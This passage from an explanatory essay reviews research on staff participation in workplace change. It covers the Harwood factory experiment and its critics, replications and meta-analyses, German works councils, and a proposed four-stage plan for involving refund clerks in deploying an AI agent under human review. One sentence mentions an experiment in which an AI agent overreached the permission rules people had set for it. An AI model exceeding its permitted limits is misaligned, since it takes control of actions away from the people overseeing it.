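Bartlem and Locke (1981) objected that the groups differed in more than participation. The participating groups also got extra training and a fuller explanation of why costs had to fall, and the engineers set the new rate by timing operators from these groups, which may have made it seem fairer. Any of these differences could prevent trouble without staff having a say. The second trial with the pressers doesn't answer this objection, because they got all of these along with participation.

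As part of a fuller explanation, Coch and French showed the participating workers two similar garments and told them that one had sold in 1946 for twice what the other sold for in 1947. Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, doubt that prices had fallen so far, since US consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. A general rise doesn't rule out a fall in the price of these pyjamas, but nobody seems to have given the workers a chance to check the claim. Desmond and Wilson think that a union official trained in pay rates would have asked about it.

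The factory had a union, which had won the right to negotiate piece rates at the end of 1946. One defender of the experiment wrote that the union had fully supported it. William Gomberg, who headed the union's engineering department, replied that the union had not known about the experiment. The factory's owner, Alfred Marrow, confirmed that the experiment had not been announced but thought the union had probably known. The first draft of Coch and French's article mentioned a strong union, but the published version refers to the union only once, over a dispute about seniority. Desmond and Wilson call Harwood a cautionary tale about managers who treat their own goals as everybody's.

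The pressers were also an odd choice for comparison. According to Desmond and Wilson, Kurt Lewin, who had overseen the Harwood research, had already singled them out as a group that limited its output and turned on a member who produced too much. They might have resisted the change more than the folders did, no matter how the company introduced it.

Lawrence discussed the experiment in *How to Deal With Resistance to Change*, first published in 1954. He considered it the most systematic study of resistance in a factory, but he didn't think participation was enough to explain or prevent resistance. He thought people usually resist what a change does to their relationships at work, and seldom its technical side. He warned that participation fails when managers use it as a device to get people to do what the managers want. For example, a refund clerk whom colleagues used to consult about difficult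 claims might learn the new software without complaint but resent no longer being consulted, and a workshop on the new screen's colours would not address that.

Many later writers leave these problems out. For example, *Revisiting resistance to change and how to manage it* (Warrick, 2023) reports that the degree of participation did most to reduce resistance at Harwood. That may be true, but the experiment shows only that a combination of participation, information, training and a say over pay worked better than an announcement in the office.

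### Replications and reviews

French ran another experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory, which he published with Israel and Ås in 1960. The groups that took part in planning the change produced no more than the comparison groups. Relations with management improved somewhat, mainly among workers who thought they should have that much say. The Norwegian workers decided less important matters than the Harwood workers and did not set their own pay rates, so the experiment was a weaker test of participation. Gomberg did not object to the later experiments in Norway and at other Harwood plants, because the unions there knew about them. Desmond and Wilson suggest that these studies attracted less attention because they were less successful.

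Harwood also tried participation across a whole company. In 1962 it bought Weldon, a failing competitor whose owners had made every decision themselves, down to minor repairs. Consultants trained managers and supervisors to share decisions, and groups of workers and supervisors solved production problems together. Productivity fell at first, and managers found it hard to watch subordinates struggle with tasks they could have done faster themselves. By the end of 1963, Weldon was performing nearly as well as Harwood's own plants. Product defects eventually fell by 37% and customer returns by 57%. No one can say how much of the recovery came from participation, because engineers were modernising the factory at the same time, and the company had also reorganised production and opened a training centre.

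Reviews that combine many studies find that participation has modest effects. Miller and Monge (1986) found an average correlation of 0.34 between participation and job satisfaction, and 0.15 between participation and productivity. With a correlation of 0.15, about 55 of every 100 workers with more say than average would also be more productive than average, compared with 50 if participation made no difference. With a correlation of 0.34, about 61 would be more satisfied than average. Wagner (1994) reanalyzed the data from earlier reviews and concluded that the effects on performance and satisfaction were real but so small that their practical value was doubtful.

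Wagner also found that the largest effects came from studies in which the same people reported both how much say they had and how they felt or performed. A clerk who is pleased with the new agent may remember the meetings as more open than they were. Much of the research on reactions to change consists of such surveys, taken at one time. Oreg, Vakola and Armenakis (2011) reviewed 60 years of quantitative studies and found that participation tends to go with more favourable reactions to change. But a single survey can't show which came first, and managers may consult staff more when a change is already going well.

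### Consultation over AI and robots

Research on participation in AI projects is much newer. The experiment closest to the refund company's situation is *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), done for the OECD, which tested consultation about software that does part of a manager's job. Workers in three German manufacturing firms tried a simulation of such a system, which the experimenters could adjust to affect productivity and the quality of the work. Workers, managers and members of the works council, an elected staff committee, then discussed how the system should operate. They agreed on designs that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

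That judgement came from people who had just negotiated the designs, so it is a forecast rather than a result. Milanez wants to repeat the experiment with more participants and in other industries and countries. The experiment's method is still useful because people saw what a setting did before they had to agree to it. Clerks who have never worked with an agent can't easily say what its limits should be. The refund company can show them what different limits do by running the agent on old claims.

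German law distinguishes between consulting a works council and deciding jointly with it. An employer that plans to use AI in its work processes must inform the works council in good time and discuss the plan with it, but can then decide alone. If software can monitor employees' conduct or performance, the works council must agree to its introduction and use. When the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Under these rules, a shop with a works council could probably buy a refund agent after a discussion, but would need the council's consent to log which attachments each operator opens or to score operators on how well they catch planted errors.

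Stronger evidence on jobs comes from a study of industrial robots by Dauth, Findeisen and Schlenker, which combined German employment records with data on which plants had adopted robots and which had works councils. When a plant adopted robots, its existing workers were less likely to leave or lose their jobs if it had a works council. Older workers, who find it harder to change employers, benefited most. The advantage was smaller where workers were scarce and costly to replace, since firms there already had reason to keep them.

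The protection did not appear to reduce productivity. Plants with works councils did not buy more robots than other plants, but they bought better ones, trained workers more while introducing the robots, and had higher productivity growth afterwards. This may be because a firm that can't easily dismiss people has more to gain from making them useful. However, works councils aren't assigned to plants at random, so plants that have one may differ in other ways, such as better management, that also help them use robots well.

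A works council has legal powers and several years to use them, so these findings are weak evidence about the effects of an afternoon workshop. Robots also replaced mainly physical work, and their mistakes are usually easier to see than a wrongly refused refund. For the refund company, the study is mostly evidence that a company can protect its staff and also introduce a machine successfully.

### Four stages for the refund team

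Kochan and colleagues at MIT argue that staff should have a voice throughout an AI project, starting when the problem is defined. The stages below are a proposal for applying this idea to the refund desk. The company would need to adapt them if the agent is already in use.

**Defining the problem.** The manager explains what is wrong, for example that customers wait six days for a refund, and for a week the clerks record where the time goes. Suppose they find that deciding a claim takes eight minutes, while waiting for the warehouse to confirm the return takes four days. An agent that decides claims would hardly shorten the wait, but one that chases the warehouse for confirmation might. The clerks' findings can only guide the choice of product if the company asks for them before it chooses.

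The company also has to say at this point what will happen to jobs. Clerks who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to explain how to automate them. A written promise that the agent will cause no dismissals for two years would help. If the company can't promise that, it should say so and expect less cooperation from clerks, since a vague reassurance will damage every later stage when it turns out to be false.

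**Designing the agent's limits and the new roles.** The company runs the agent on 1,000 finished claims without letting it contact anyone, and compares its decisions with the original ones. If the agent gets 2% wrong and the clerks originally got 5% wrong, there will be about 68 disagreements. Each of the eight clerks can examine eight or nine of them in a little over an hour. The clerks sort the claims into those the agent may settle, those it may only draft a decision on, and those it must hand over. Foreign receipts and letters that mention a death would probably come up here.

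The clerks and the manager then agree on the list, how many cases an operator reviews in a day, what else she does, and who may stop the agent. Each clerk should write down her views before the group discussion, because some people will not contradict a manager or a confident colleague in public. The manager can keep some decisions, such as the budget, as long as everybody knows which ones.

The clerks help design the training by supplying practice cases from their own experience and pointing out which planted errors look artificial. A clerk who helps write the planted errors should not be scored on them. The team also agrees on who sees individual results and what the company may do with them. If the clerks fear that the scores will decide who keeps their job, they will treat practice as a test and hide what they don't understand.

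Before the launch, the company sets dates for reviews after it, say at one month and then every three months. At each review, the team looks at its results on planted errors and sampled claims, and at objections from staff and customers, and can then widen or narrow the agent's limits. If the clerks and the manager disagree, the narrower limit should apply until a named person outside the desk has decided and given reasons. Without these reviews, the clerks lose their influence when the agent starts, just as they begin to learn what it gets wrong.

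Six two-hour meetings with all eight clerks take 96 staff hours, or €2,880 at €30 an hour. In that time, the clerks could decide 720 claims by hand, fewer than the desk receives in a day. The delay before the agent starts may be a bigger drawback.

### Whether better terms explain the effect

Participation might reduce resistance only when it gets staff better terms, such as more pay, safer jobs or lower targets. If so, a company could offer those terms without holding the meetings.

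Several findings fit this view. The Harwood workers who took part helped set their own piece rates, and resistance fell. The Norwegian workers had no say over pay, and their output was no better. Bonuses helped win over several of the Pakistani football makers, though nobody had invited the cutters to redesign the die. The German works councils had legal power to bargain, so they could change what happened to workers' jobs as well as how managers talked to workers.

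The Harwood pressers are evidence on the other side, since they complained and held back output even though their new rate was slightly generous. They presumably had no reason to believe that the rate was fair, because others had set it without them. Helping to set a rate can make people trust it even if the figure comes out the same. It is also hard to argue that the participating groups simply got a better deal, since Desmond and Wilson find that the groups' pay did not rise to match their extra effort.

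The terms of the change therefore probably explain a good part of the effect, and trust in those terms explains some of the rest. Managers still have reason to involve staff, because they don't know in advance which terms matter. One clerk may want a higher wage, while another wants to keep deciding difficult claims. But the evidence gives little reason to expect less resistance if participation leaves out the terms, for example if clerks can choose the screen colours but not discuss their targets or jobs.

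### Whether acceptance weakens scrutiny

Unlike the pyjama workers with their new method, refund operators have to doubt the agent. At Harwood, less hostility and higher output counted as success. Refund operators who like the agent and approve its decisions quickly could meet the same measures while letting more errors through, so participation that wins them over might encourage complacency.

Having a say in the change at the start may make people less careful in supervising the agent later. Lewin thought that a group decision lasts because people tend to stick to what they have decided and feel committed to their group. That is useful when the group has decided to produce 90 units an hour, but awkward when it has decided that the agent can be trusted with small claims. In Yan's experiment, people who had written their own permission rules were more lenient towards the agent's overreach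 than those without rules, although they wrote the rules alone, not as a team taking part in a change at work.

Other evidence suggests that people can trust a system and still check it. In the Berlin experiments, students who had seen the aid fail early came to trust it again but kept checking it. Taking part in the design could have a similar effect, because clerks who have examined the agent's mistakes on old claims know where to look. No study seems to have measured whether operators who helped introduce an AI agent catch more or fewer of its errors.

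The possible loss has to be weighed against what the clerks contribute. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors a day, ten of them on foreign receipts. The team reviews 48% of its decisions at random and catches 60% of the errors it sees, so about 14 errors a day reach customers. Now suppose the clerks take part and have the agent hand over all foreign receipts, but become so fond of it that they catch only 50% of the errors they see. If the clerks decide the foreign receipts correctly, ten errors remain, of which about 7.6 reach customers. The desk is better off despite the weaker checking, though the change adds about four hours' work a day. If the clerks had not found the problem with foreign receipts, their weaker checking would have let through about one more error a day.

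The company can reduce the risk by making checks part of what the group agrees to. For example, the group could agree that the agent may settle claims under €50 as long as a monthly sample shows fewer than one error in 100. That commits people to checking the agent rather than to the agent itself. Somebody outside the group should run the sample and plant the errors, because people who helped to design the limits may be reluctant to find fault with them.

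Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen give another reason not to count a lack of complaints as a success, which is that Harwood's workers may have shown less hostility because they suspected the researchers would report them to top management. They add that low staff turnover can simply mean there are few other jobs nearby. At the refund desk, a manager would learn more from the number of justified objections and the share of planted errors caught than from a survey of how much staff like the agent.

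A single trial could test both worries. Some teams would negotiate the agent's limits, the targets and the job guarantees. Other teams, chosen at random, would have the same terms announced to them, with the same explanation and training. Any difference in resistance would then come from taking part, not the terms. Planting errors after one month and again after six would test whether the teams that took part check less carefully. Like the trial of training, this one would need far more operators than a single desk has.
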